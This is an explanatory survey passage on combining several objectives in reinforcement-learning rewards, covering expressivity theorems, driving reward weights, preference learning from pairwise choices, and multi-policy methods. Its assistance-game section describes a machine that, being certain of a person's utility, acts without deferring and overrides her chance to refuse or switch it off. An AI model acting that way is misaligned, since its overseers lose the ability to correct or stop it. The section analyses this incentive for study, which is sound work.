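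Skalse and Abate show that no single reward without memory can reproduce the rankings given by maximin, lexicographic priority or two kinds of threshold rule, except in trivial cases such as a threshold that every policy meets. Adding memory helps with only some of these rules. A reward that depends on the totals so far can reproduce the ranking if the designer combines each run's scores before averaging across runs. If the designer averages first, no reward can, even one that depends on the whole history, because under any single reward a mix of policies earns the average of what they earn separately.

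### Ranking every policy or only picking the best

These results concern the ranking of all policies. Finding a reward that makes one chosen policy the best is much easier. To get C, the designer could give the robot a reward of 1 for each action that C would take and 0 for any other action. This reward selects C, although no weighted sum of speed and safety does, because it measures agreement with C rather than speed or safety. Skalse and Abate note that the same method works for any policy that doesn't randomise or depend on the past, so the question is almost trivial under this easier standard.

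They use the stricter standard because training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward also needs to rank imperfect policies correctly. A robot that agrees with C on 95% of its actions might differ only where C brakes for pedestrians, and the reward for agreement would still score it highly. The trick also requires the designer to know the desired behaviour in every situation, in which case there would be little need for the robot to learn it.

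The stricter standard may still be too demanding. A designer may not care whether the reward ranks D above or below A if training is sure to find something better than both. Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that no single Markovian reward captures a whole maximin ranking, but it doesn't show that every such reward would lead the robot to behave badly.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Skalse and Abate compare their result to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about groups of people. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, that the group's preferences do too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant.

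If we replace people with objectives, Harsanyi's theorem is close to Skalse and Abate's. Theirs isn't simply a special case of his, because his assumes finitely many outcomes and covers every lottery over them. A robot can have infinitely many possible histories, and it can bring about only the lotteries that some policy produces.

Harsanyi's conditions allow negative weights. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, uses Harsanyi's condition about indifference because it allows for deviant preferences. If everyone but a sociopath is indifferent, the group may want the opposite of what the sociopath wants. A designer combining speed and safety would want a stronger condition, that dominance always counts in a policy's favour, which makes the weights positive. Harsanyi also assumes that everyone agrees about the probabilities.

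The theorem doesn't determine which weights to use. It also assumes that the group can rank any two options. Without that assumption, the group's preferences may have a multi-utility representation. Harsanyi's argument then applies to each utility function in the set, so each is a weighted sum, but the weights can differ between functions. A designer who accepts all of Harsanyi's conditions except completeness can therefore end up with a range of weights, like the designer who was sure only that the weight on speed lay between 0.4 and 0.6.

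### Acceptable policies and lists of rewards

A designer may only want to sort policies into acceptable and unacceptable. Abel and colleagues' *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that no scalar Markovian reward can capture some tasks of this kind. In a version of one such task, the robot drives back and forth between two roads and can be fast or slow on each. The designer wants it to be fast on exactly one road and doesn't care which.

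No single reward makes both acceptable policies optimal without also making both unacceptable ones optimal. The two acceptable policies together earn the same total reward as the two unacceptable ones, because each pair is fast once and slow once on each road. So if both acceptable policies earn the maximum, both unacceptable ones must too.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) solves this case with two rewards and a minimum total for each. Each fast drive earns (1, −1) and each slow drive earns (0, 0). With a discount factor of 0.9, always driving fast totals (10, −10), always driving slowly totals (0, 0), and the two acceptable policies total roughly (4.7, −4.7) and (5.3, −5.3). If the minimums are 2 and −8, only the acceptable policies meet both.

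Miura proves that this works for any division of non-random policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, as long as policies with the same action frequencies are in the same group. Each non-random policy is a corner of the set of possible frequencies, so a flat cut can remove one unacceptable corner and leave all the others. Each cut corresponds to one reward with its own minimum. The designer never needs more rewards than there are unacceptable policies, but that number can be very large. The designer has less freedom when policies can be random, because accepting both A and B this way means also accepting every mix of them.

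The result is evidence that several rewards can express more than a single reward can, but not that Pareto preferences can. The second reward in the example is the first with its sign reversed, and the extra expressiveness comes from the minimums, which keep the total between 2 and 8. Under Pareto dominance, these two rewards would leave every pair of policies unranked or tied. Miura leaves an approach based on the Pareto frontier for later work.

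### Objectives with different discount rates

A Markovian reward may be unable to express even a plain weighted sum of objectives if the objectives discount the future at different rates. Pitis illustrates this with an agent that can work or play each day. Playing earns 0.5, with a daily discount factor of 0.5, and working earns 0.3, with a daily discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds up the two discounted totals.

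| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent should play today and start work tomorrow. Seen from today, playing tomorrow is worth 0.25 and working tomorrow 0.27. But when tomorrow comes, playing is worth 0.5 again and working only 0.3, so the agent puts off work for another day. It does this every day and ends up following the worst plan in the table.

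Pitis proves that no method of combining objectives can meet three requirements if every objective matters and the discount rates can be anything. The combined preferences must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The agent must be indifferent between options that are equally good on every objective. Its preferences must also be consistent over time, so that what it wants today for tomorrow's choice is what it will want tomorrow. Together, these requirements imply that the combined discount rate equals each objective's rate, which is impossible if those rates differ.

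The agent can escape if it remembers how long it has been running. Seen from the first day, the relative weight of work grows by a factor of 1.8 each day (0.9 / 0.5), and an agent that tracks this weight will play once and then work. Pitis's general solution adds one parameter per objective to track these weights, which makes the reward Markovian in the enlarged situations, though not in the original ones.

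The designer of the delivery robot can avoid the problem by discounting speed and safety at the same rate. That is harder when the objectives represent different people. Pitis gives the example of a household robot that serves a couple, who need not be equally patient.

### Is one reward enough?

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that maximising reward is sufficient to explain intelligence and all its associated abilities. They meant a scalar reward, which they said can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regarded methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases.

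Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that scalar reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry. They point to the known limits of weighted sums and argue that an agent can adapt quickly to new goals if it keeps its objectives separate. For example, if the town decides that safety matters more, a robot that has learned about speed and safety separately can switch policies almost at once, while a robot that has seen only their sum has to learn again.

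Their reply also appeals to biology. Evolution selects only for reproductive success, they say, but animals have many drives, such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain. They doubt that one signal could combine these, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. Pitis's theorem gives this point some formal support. But *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that having many drives doesn't by itself defeat the scalar view. A fixed function can combine the drives into one number, and if their importance varies with circumstances, the state can include those circumstances. Constraints are a greater problem. If an animal needs to forage half the time, for instance, its best policy may have to be random, whereas every scalar reward has a best policy that doesn't randomise.

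Vamplew and colleagues assume that the agent's goal is to maximise some measure of utility that captures the desired trade-offs, so none of this is a defence of incomplete preferences. They object to a single reward mainly because it limits which trade-offs an agent can make, and only partly because it fixes them too early.

### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, study preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories of what the agent observed and did. They find that a Markovian reward can represent such preferences exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence, continuity and a new one called temporal γ-indifference. They allow the discount to vary from one event to another.

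Under the new axiom, putting the same event before two histories multiplies the strength of the agent's preference between them by a fixed factor, the discount for that event. When the discount is 1 and the two histories are equally likely, the agent shouldn't care which of them the event comes before. The worst-objective rule, applied to each run's totals, violates this axiom. Take an event that scores (3, 1) and two histories that score (2, 0) and (0, 2). Putting the event before the first history gives totals of (5, 1) and (0, 2), whose minimums are 1 and 0, an average of 0.5. Putting it before the second gives (2, 0) and (3, 3), whose minimums are 0 and 3, an average of 1.5. No other discount would help, because the rule ranks the two histories equally on their own but not when the event comes before each.

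A threshold on the averages violates independence. If the robot's average safety must be at least 4, the designer prefers C to A, because A fails. But when each is mixed evenly with B, C's mix scores (3.5, 7.5) and A's scores (6, 6). Both pass, and A's mix is faster, so the preference reverses. The threshold also violates continuity. A policy that scores (8, 4) would just pass and would beat C, but mixing in any chance of A would bring its average safety below 4 and put it behind C.

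Bowling and colleagues use a similar example and conclude that lists of rewards can express more than a single reward because they break at least one axiom. A defender of scalar reward can reply that goals that break the axioms are defective, which is more convincing for some axioms than for others. The reversal above makes sense if the designer has set a limit on total risk, since B's careful days leave room for A's fast ones. Many sensible rules limit a total in this way, and they violate independence.

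Continuity is perhaps the easiest axiom to give up. Hausner proved in 1954 that without it, preferences that are complete and transitive and satisfy independence can still be represented by lists of utilities in order of priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this result to agents that act over time, provided that past events don't affect preferences about the future. It also shows how to get exactly two levels, where one outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, is worse than any lottery without it. The agent then minimises the chance of that outcome and uses ordinary reward only to choose between policies that are equally safe.

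Unlike an agent with a limit on average risk, such an agent keeps many of the convenient properties of one with a scalar reward. However, two ways of driving through a town will almost never have exactly the same chance of a fatal accident, so speed would almost never affect the agent's choice. The method suits tasks in which some policies carry no risk of the worst outcome.

### The place of completeness

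Completeness is the first of the five axioms, and the robot whose trade-offs are left open violates it. Bowling and colleagues say little to defend the axiom, and they cite both Chang's discussion of virtues such as justice and mercy and Aumann's theory. As they say, their theorem therefore settles the reward hypothesis only in the sense that it lists the conditions under which the hypothesis holds.

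Their framework can still leave policies unranked. They count one policy as at least as good as another if its expected running total is never lower from some time onwards. Without discounting, one policy's running totals could go 1, 0, 1, 0 forever while another's went 0, 1, 0, 1. Neither stays ahead, so neither is at least as good as the other. An extra tenth of a point for one of them wouldn't change this, so by the small-improvement test they are unranked rather than tied. This gap comes from comparing endless histories by their finite beginnings, not from a conflict between objectives.

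Most work on what rewards can express considers only complete rankings, by definition. Skalse and Abate's theorem covers only rules that rank every pair of policies. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of stating an objective, including several rewards, temporal logic and rewards that depend on a limited memory. They find that none is both the most expressive and easy to optimise, and that many pairs of methods can each express something the other cannot. The comparison shows that there are many kinds of complete ranking a Markovian reward cannot express, but it doesn't cover incomplete rankings, because all 17 methods rank policies completely by definition.

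Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat a reward as an expression in a language and a preference between policies as its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two rewards mean the same thing if they order policies in the same way. In these terms, a single number per policy cannot express "neither is better, and they are not equal". Abel and Ho mention Chang's and Aumann's doubts about comparing everything and leave open which axioms goals should satisfy.

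## Trade-offs settled unseen in reward design and preference data

Designers usually write a reward formula, or collect people's choices and fit scores to them, rather than start with a ranking of policies and look for a reward that expresses it. Either way, they set an exchange rate between objectives that they may never have worked out. Self-driving cars give the clearest examples, because researchers have published their formulas and anyone can calculate the exchange rates from them.

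### The weights in a driving planner

A self-driving car's planner minimises a weighted sum of penalties. Wang notes that much of the engineering literature studies how sensitive planners are to the weights and looks for ranges that work reliably across driving conditions. Such a range has a different meaning from the delivery robot's range of 0.4 to 0.6. The engineers know that the car drives tolerably at every weight in the range, but they may have no view on how each weight divides risk between passengers and pedestrians.

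Cars that learn to drive usually maximise a similar sum. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a driving benchmark, adds up nine terms for reaching the goal, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane alignment, lane centring, speed, reversing and elapsed time. It trains one network on nearly all of these terms and an otherwise identical network on three of them. The collision coefficient is 3 in the longer reward and 0.5 in the shorter one. In the longer reward, the coefficient is 0.05 for comfort and 0.000025 for time. The paper publishes these coefficients, but they don't show on their own how many minutes of delay one crash is worth, because that also depends on how the designers measure each term.

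The choice of reward terms also affects the trade-off. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists rewards for keeping a safe time gap behind the car ahead and penalties for a short time to collision. A reward with both terms penalises tailgating twice. Leaving a term out gives it a weight of zero, and *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) cites nine publications whose driving rewards omit comfort.

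### The crash rates that published rewards accept

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, found a way to turn a reward's weights into a crash rate. They gathered 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total reward for a successful trip, for a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and for a car that stays parked. They then looked for the chance of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected reward:

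reward(parked) = p × reward(success) + (1 − p) × reward(crash).

At that point there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and the trip with the crash covers half the distance, so

kilometres per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip.

Suppose a two-kilometre trip earns a reward of 10 if it succeeds and −90 if it ends in a crash, and a parked car earns 0. Driving and parking then have equal expected reward when the probability of success, p, is 0.9, which means nine successful trips per crash, or one crash every 19 kilometres. If the designer would accept only one crash per million kilometres, the penalty would have to be about 5 million, more than 50,000 times as large. Few people who chose the original rewards would guess that the error was so large.

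Seven of the nine published rewards gave a higher total to the car that crashed halfway than to the parked car. Even the strictest of the nine allowed a crash rate about 2,000 times Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, where the standards of real roads don't apply.

These figures are not the crash rates of the trained cars. All nine were research systems, and even a lenient reward function scores a safe trip above a crash, so a car that can avoid crashing without losing reward still has reason to do so. The leniency matters when avoiding a crash means losing reward elsewhere. Abouelazm and colleagues repeat an example from Knox and colleagues in which an obstacle blocks the road and the car is penalized for every time step it waits. With a penalty of 0.1 per step and a collision penalty of 10, waiting more than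 100 steps loses more reward than driving into the obstacle.

One practical argument for small penalties is that a car that is still learning crashes often, so under a heavy penalty its best option at first is not to move, and it may never learn anything else. *CaRL* (2025) reports that a common learning algorithm, trained in large batches on a detailed reward, got stuck not driving at all on many routes, because a stationary car still scored well for position and orientation. A simpler reward, which is highest when the car completes its route without an infraction, avoided the problem. Knox and colleagues instead suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves, which requires the designer to decide what that value is. They also propose measuring the whole reward in money, which would at least let people see how much of one objective the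 reward trades for another.

The eight research teams that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had all written a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or the terms by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. A team that works this way checks only the behaviour it sees in its tests, and the weights determine what the car does in all other situations.

More recent rewards can fail the same test. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives its car 25 for success, −10 for hitting another vehicle, and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same as for leaving the road. A parked car earns nothing. By Knox and colleagues' method, these final rewards alone would favor driving over staying parked even if the car hit a pedestrian on up to 62% of its trips. The smaller rewards for speed and progress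 would raise that figure. The paper uses a form of safe reinforcement learning, though, so the reward may not be the only safeguard against collisions.

*Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) says that a driving reward should combine conflicting objectives into a single number, but suggests ordering the objectives in a hierarchy. It also considers learning the reward from recordings of expert drivers, which takes a lot of good data and produces a reward that is hard to explain.

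### How pairs of choices become one score

Developers of language models rarely write the whole reward by hand, because nobody has a formula for a good answer. Instead, they learn it from comparisons in which the model writes two answers to the same question and a human rater picks one. The developers fit a reward model to many such choices, use it to score answers, and train the language model to write answers with high scores.

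The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. If r(X) is the score of X, then

chance that the rater picks X over Y = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y))).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen over the other, and an option that leads by 0.94 has a 72% chance. These chances depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves them unchanged. The fitting procedure searches for the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

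A rater's judgment that two answers can't be compared can be lost at several points. Often the form doesn't offer that option, and Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, write that the people who supply preference data generally have to pick one of the two answers. Where raters can decline to choose, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, find that developers commonly discard the pair.

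Recording the answer as a tie is no better. Suppose a rater prefers A+ to A but can't compare either with B. If each "can't compare" counts as half a win for each option, the best-fitting scores put B between A and A+, and the model predicts that she would pick A+ over B 68% of the time, though she expressed no preference between them. The reward model fails this small-improvement test because a single score per option can't represent an incomplete ranking.

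### A rater with two utilities

Benavoli and colleagues describe what a forced answer might look like from the inside. Their rater has two utilities, here speed and safety, and no fixed weight between them. Each time she has to answer, she draws a fresh weight on speed from a bell-shaped distribution with mean t, and picks whichever option has the higher weighted sum. A strength parameter s controls how closely the weights cluster around the mean. When s is large, the chance that she picks X over Y is approximately

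Φ( gap / (τ × conflict) ), with τ = √(t(1 − t)/s).

The gap is X's lead in the weighted sum at the mean weight. The conflict is the absolute difference between X's lead on speed and its lead on safety. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.

With a mean weight of 0.5 and a strength of 100, τ is 0.05 and about 95% of her weights fall between 0.4 and 0.6, so she closely resembles the designer who was sure only of that range. A+ leads B by 9 on speed and trails by 8 on safety, so the gap is 0.5 and the conflict is 17. The formula then gives Φ(0.59), or about 72%.

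| Pair | Gap at the mean weight | How often she picks the first |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | 0.5 | always |
| A+ or B | 0.5 | 72% |
| A or B | 0 | 50% |
| A or C | 1 | 99% |
| C or D | 1 | always |

Each of her answers was right for the weight she had in mind, and she never picks a dominated option. But a standard learner treats the 72% as a mild preference with some noise, and the other 28% as mistakes. The standard model also assumes that equal gaps produce equal frequencies, yet in the first two rows the same gap of 0.5 gives certainty in one case and 72% in the other. Repeating each pair many times could reveal this mismatch, though preference datasets seldom repeat a pair often enough with the same person.

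### When an assistant asks her

Benavoli and colleagues use this rater to study when a machine would let a person overrule it. In their assistance game, which builds on work by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a machine proposes a change to the status quo, then makes it at once, does nothing, or defers to the person, who approves the change or switches the machine off. The machine tries to maximise the person's utility, which it must infer from her past choices. The following results are for a single utility.

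| | Machine certain of her utility | Machine uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She never errs | deferring is as good as the best alternative | deferring is always optimal |
| She sometimes errs | deferring is never optimal | depends on the numbers |

A machine that is uncertain about a person's preferences can gain by asking her, but if it already has them right, asking can only make its choices worse, because she might answer wrongly.

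The rater who draws fresh weights belongs in the bottom row, although she never errs by her own standards. Suppose the status quo is B, the proposal is A+, and the machine's estimate, held with certainty, is that she values A+ at 6.5 and B at 6. Making the change gains 0.5, while deferring to her gains only 0.36, because she would approve the change 72% of the time. The machine therefore makes the change without asking, even when she would have kept B, the safer policy. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the usual alignment procedure is "flawed from the start".

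That is stronger than what they prove, because their result assumes the machine is certain of her utility. Suppose instead that it assigns equal probability to her mean weight being 0.4 or 0.6. Making the change still gains 0.5 on average, but deferring now gains about 1.05, because she will usually refuse if her mean weight is 0.4 and approve if it is 0.6. The machine therefore asks her, even though it learned from forced choices and treats some of her answers as mistakes.

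Their experiment supports the case for tracking uncertainty. They simulated 1,000 people, gave the machine 30 noisy preferences from each, and compared four ways of estimating utilities. The method that produced a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network does, never deferred. The methods that tracked uncertainty, even roughly, made similar decisions to one another. However, each simulated person had a single utility, so the experiment doesn't test whether an "incomparable" answer would help.

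If a person may say that two options are incomparable, the machine learns two utilities instead of one and compares its own actions by dominance. The person keeps the status quo unless the proposal is better. Suppose B is the status quo and A+ is the proposal. Deferring to the person leads to utilities of (2, 10) and acting at once leads to (11, 2), so each action is better on one utility and neither dominates. There is a proof that, in general, deferring to a person who never errs is never dominated, whether or not the machine is uncertain.

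But acting at once isn't dominated here either. Benavoli and colleagues say that the machine then remains undecided and takes no action, but a machine that follows maximality could pick A+. To get the result they want, the designer has to add something like Bewley's rule of keeping what one has, or an instruction to ask whenever the options are unranked. Benavoli and colleagues also expect that a machine learning several utilities will be less certain and so defer more often, which is plausible but not part of the proof.

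### What a forced choice is good for

Forced choices are quick to collect, since a rater only has to click, and every click goes into the data. They also prevent raters from using "can't compare" to skip the hard questions, which are often the ones the developer most needs answered.

The label is also ambiguous. Drago and colleagues, following earlier work by Tsoukias and Vincke, distinguish a perceived conflict between the options from cases where the request is unclear, information is missing or the rater is being somewhat irrational. Benavoli and colleagues add the case of a rater with one utility who can't detect small differences. If she notices only differences above 1, she might call A+ and A incomparable, although A+ is faster and no less safe. A rater with two utilities would pick A+. A few such pairs, in which one option plainly dominates, would therefore help show how a rater is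 using the label, but they wouldn't remove Wang's doubt that ordinary raters can use it reliably in large numbers.

Forced answers also contain information that is lost when raters can decline to rank a pair. Benavoli and colleagues show a learner recovering two utilities from 100 choices among 60 options, where the simulated person could keep both options. The learner recovers each utility only up to an increasing transformation, so it learns the order of the options on each objective but not the distances between them. It could not distinguish a speed of 10 for A from a speed of 1,000. The forced answers in the table above do reveal the rater's average exchange rate, and discarding that information seems wasteful if the developer must eventually produce a single ranking. The best data would probably contain both kinds of answer, with some pairs repeated.

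Drago and colleagues built a model for data with four possible answers: a preference either way, indifference and incomparability. It extends Bradley–Terry by giving each answer its own score. The score for a preference rises with the total lead across the objectives, and the score for "incomparable" rises with how unevenly that lead is spread. With plausible settings (0.5 for sensitivity to conflict, 0.5 for the tendency to answer "equal" and 0 for the tendency to answer "incomparable"), the model predicts "incomparable" for A+ and B about 99% of the time. For C and D, the most likely answer is a preference for C, at 47%.

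If the sensitivity to conflict is set above about 0.71, a large gain in speed with no change in safety is more likely to count as incomparable than as an improvement, which contradicts dominance.

Drago and colleagues also prove that fitting any sensible model of this kind is a non-convex problem, so the search may get stuck at a false low point in the error. Bradley–Terry avoids this because its error is convex in the score differences. With several objectives, the model must fit the answer "incomparable" well when X is much faster and Y much safer, or the reverse, but poorly when the two are equal. The error is therefore low at both ends and high in between, which is impossible for a convex function. They also assume that the developer knows how many objectives there are, because finding the smallest number that fits the data is computationally intractable in general.

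### One reward model for people who disagree

The example so far has a single rater, but a 72% majority for A+ could also come from 100 raters, of whom 72 firmly prefer A+ and 28 firmly prefer B. The Bradley–Terry model assigns the same scores in both cases, so the reward model combines the raters' preferences by a rule that the developer may never have chosen.

Suppose half the raters put a weight of 0.9 on speed and the other half put 0.1, and they compare all pairs of A, B, C and D equally often. Raters who favor speed rank A first, then C, D and B. Those who favor safety rank B first, then C, D and A. C beats A half the time, B half the time and D every time, while A and B each win half of their comparisons. At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so C, which wins most often, gets the highest score.

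If D is removed from the data, A, B and C each win half of their comparisons, so they tie. C came first only because the data included D, a policy that everyone ranks below C. Averaging the raters' weights would give a third result, since A and B both beat C at the average weight of 0.5.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the answers but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is. They prove that, with hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks options by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. They propose learning a spread of scores for each option instead of a single score. In the example, A and B would have wide spreads and C a narrow one, which would alert the developer to the disagreement.

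Merging can even reverse a preference that every rater shares. Suppose 60% of raters put a weight of 0.6 on speed and 40% put 0.05. They compare A with B, and C with a new policy E that scores (21, 4). Both times the first group chooses the faster policy and the second chooses the safer one, so both splits are 60 to 40. To fit these equal splits, a simple reward model that adds a multiple of speed to a multiple of safety must give A the same lead over B as it gives E over C. But E gains 16 points of speed over C, twice what A gains over B, and gives up only 1 point of safety where A gives up 8. The leads can be equal only if the multiple of safety is negative. The best fit gives about 0.024 for each point of speed and −0.027 for each point of safety, and it ranks D above C, although every rater would choose C.

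Even a few comparisons between C and D would correct this error, and a more flexible model might not make it. But Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test such methods against axioms from voting theory and show that Bradley–Terry and broad generalisations of it can violate basic axioms when the reward must be linear. They also design other rules that satisfy these axioms.

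### Several rewards in one training run

Developers can keep some objectives separate for longer by scoring each one on its own, such as with one reward for correctness and another for safety. Drago and colleagues describe recent methods that ask people about each objective in turn, or ask them to judge using weights supplied by the learning system. In their view, these methods still reduce the task to a single objective. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* presents a method that changes the weights during training, but the weights at each step still set a trade-off between the objectives.

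Rubrics make the weights easier to read. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) have a language model grade each answer against a checklist written for that question. One version adds up weighted marks. Another has the model give one overall rating based on the whole checklist, so the weighting happens inside the model. On a set of medical questions, training with their best version gave results up to 28% better, in relative terms, than training on a model's simple ratings without a checklist.

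In a weighted checklist, the number of criteria matters as much as their weights. Suppose a warning to seek emergency care earns 5 points and each of six minor criteria for detail and style earns 1. An answer that gives only the warning scores 5, while one that meets every criterion except the warning scores 6. With five minor criteria the two answers would tie, so adding the sixth puts the answer without the warning ahead, even though whoever added it may have been thinking only about style.

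The training algorithm can change the trade-off again. A popular method samples several answers to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose it samples two answers and adds together two rewards, each 0 or 1. If the better answer scores 1 on one reward and both answers score 0 on the other, the totals are 1 and 0. If the better answer scores 1 on both rewards and the other answer scores 0 on both, the totals are 2 and 0. After the adjustment both cases become 1 and −1, so training favours the better answer equally strongly whether it is better in one respect or two.

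*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) identifies this problem and adjusts each reward separately before adding them. The two cases then differ, as they should. But a point of each reward now counts in inverse proportion to that reward's spread within the group. If the answers to one question have a spread of 2 on helpfulness and 0.5 on safety, a point of safety counts four times as much as a point of helpfulness. If the spreads are reversed on another question, it counts a quarter as much, even though the developer's weights haven't changed.

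## Agents that keep the trade-off open

A designer who does not want training to settle the trade-off can leave it open in the finished system. The designer can train many policies and let a person choose among them, or let the agent act alone only when every acceptable weighting leads to the same action. An agent can also plan directly with an incomplete ranking. One proposal for keeping AI systems easy to switch off deliberately leaves some pairs of options unranked, because a preference between them could be dangerous.

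### Several policies and a person to choose

When a person will choose the policy, the set they choose from should contain a best policy for anyone who might be choosing. Researchers call this a coverage set, and its size depends on what the choosers might want. If they all maximise some weighted sum of speed and safety, A and B are enough, and if they all put a weight between 0.55 and 0.7 on speed, A alone is enough. If some of them judge a policy by the lower of its two scores, the designer has to add C.

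Coverage sets can get large. Shu and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm that stored more than 1,000 neural networks for one simulated robot with three objectives. Their own system is a single network that takes a weight for each objective and generates a policy for that weighting. The first 15% of training uses equal weights to find a reasonable starting policy. After that, training repeatedly draws a few weightings, runs the policy generated for each, and updates the network to improve their average performance. On seven robot-control problems, the system did better overall than two rival methods and had fewer trained parameters than either.

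Researchers often judge such a system by its hypervolume, the size of the region of scores that its policies dominate. Measured from zero on both objectives, A and B together dominate an area of 36. Adding C raises it to 45, and adding D leaves it unchanged. A system that returned D for some weights would therefore still score 45, although anyone who chose those weights would get a worse policy than necessary. Jiang and colleagues also report the share of a system's policies that none of its others dominates, which would be three quarters here, and measure how well the system follows the weights it receives. On large problems, their graph-based network covered more of the frontier than a plain one, but they found a trade-off between coverage and following the user's weights.

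A system trained on weighted sums cannot offer C, which lies in a dent of the frontier. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, developed an algorithm that can. It is meant for designers who rule out random policies for reasons such as safety or accountability, since randomising would fill the dents. On the robot's menu it would work like this:

1. Find the fastest policy, A, and the safest, B. Every policy on the menu scores between 2 and 10 on both objectives, so the search can stay inside that square.
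2. Look for a policy that beats the lowest corner of the square, (2, 2), on both objectives. C and D both do. The algorithm takes C, which beats the corner by 3 on each objective, while D beats it by only 2.
3. Rule out everything that C dominates, including D. Also rule out anything that would beat C on both objectives, because the search would have found it.
4. Look for a policy with speed above 5 and safety above 2, and then for one with speed above 2 and safety above 5. Neither exists, so the search ends with A, B and C.

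At every stage the algorithm can give an upper limit on how far any missing policy is from those it has found. But each search requires training a policy, and the number of searches can grow quickly. If each objective spans eight points and the designer wants to come within one point of every undominated policy, the algorithm needs at most 15 searches for two objectives and at most 15,961 for five. The guarantee also depends on each search succeeding whenever a suitable policy exists, which can't be ensured with neural networks. If a search misses a suitable policy, the algorithm can correct the mistake only if a later search exposes it.

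Röpke and colleagues tested three versions of the algorithm, each with a different learning method. They compared these with two methods built for weighted sums and one built for environments without chance. For each method, the table gives the largest distance from any known undominated policy to the nearest policy the method found, averaged over five runs, so lower is better.

| Test | Objectives | New algorithm | Weighted-sum methods | Method for environments without chance |
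|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 2 | 0, 0 and 0.2 | 5.2 and 28.6 | 0 |
| Minecart | 3 | 0.54, 0.66 and 1.11 | 0.42 and 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Reacher | 4 | 2.84, 5.75 and 15.02 | 8.5 and 11.41 | 18.95 |

The new algorithm clearly beat the weighted-sum methods in Deep Sea Treasure, where the frontier has dents. The weighted-sum methods did slightly better in Minecart, which was designed to have a frontier without dents. The new algorithm generally needed more training data because it learns one policy at a time. A designer who expects no dents, or who accepts randomized policies, has less reason to use it.

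The liver study by Bertsimas and colleagues is a real-world example of computing policies first and choosing later. According to Wang, letting livers travel further gives sicker patients anywhere in the country access to them but raises costs and the risk of damage to the organ. The candidate policies came from seven distribution schemes with adjustable settings. One policy ranks all patients in the country by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance from the donor hospital.

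Suppose one patient has an urgency of 30 and is 100 km away, and another has an urgency of 34 and is 600 km away. With a penalty of one point per 100 km, they score 29 and 28, so the nearer patient gets the liver. With half that penalty, they score 29.5 and 31, so the farther patient gets it. Few people could say which penalty is right. The study's simulation estimates the consequences of each penalty, so a committee can compare those instead.

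The committee still has to choose a policy, and its members may disagree. They also have to trust a simulation based on past patients. Once they adopt a policy, the trade-off is fixed until someone changes the policy.

### Acting only when every weighting agrees

An agent that keeps the trade-off open while it works needs a way to notice that it has reached a hard choice. Wang suggests giving the agent several reward models that weigh the objectives slightly differently. The agent then prefers one option to another only when every model scores it higher. The idea comes from Hájek and Rabinowicz's comparison of permissible rankings to a jury.

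Two models are enough for the delivery robot, one with a weight of 0.4 on speed and one with 0.6.

| Pair | Model at 0.4 prefers | Model at 0.6 prefers | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | A+ | A+ | prefers A+ |
| A or B | B | A | has no preference |
| A+ or B | B | A+ | has no preference |
| A or C | A | A | prefers A |
| B or C | B | B | prefers B |
| C or D | C | C | prefers C |

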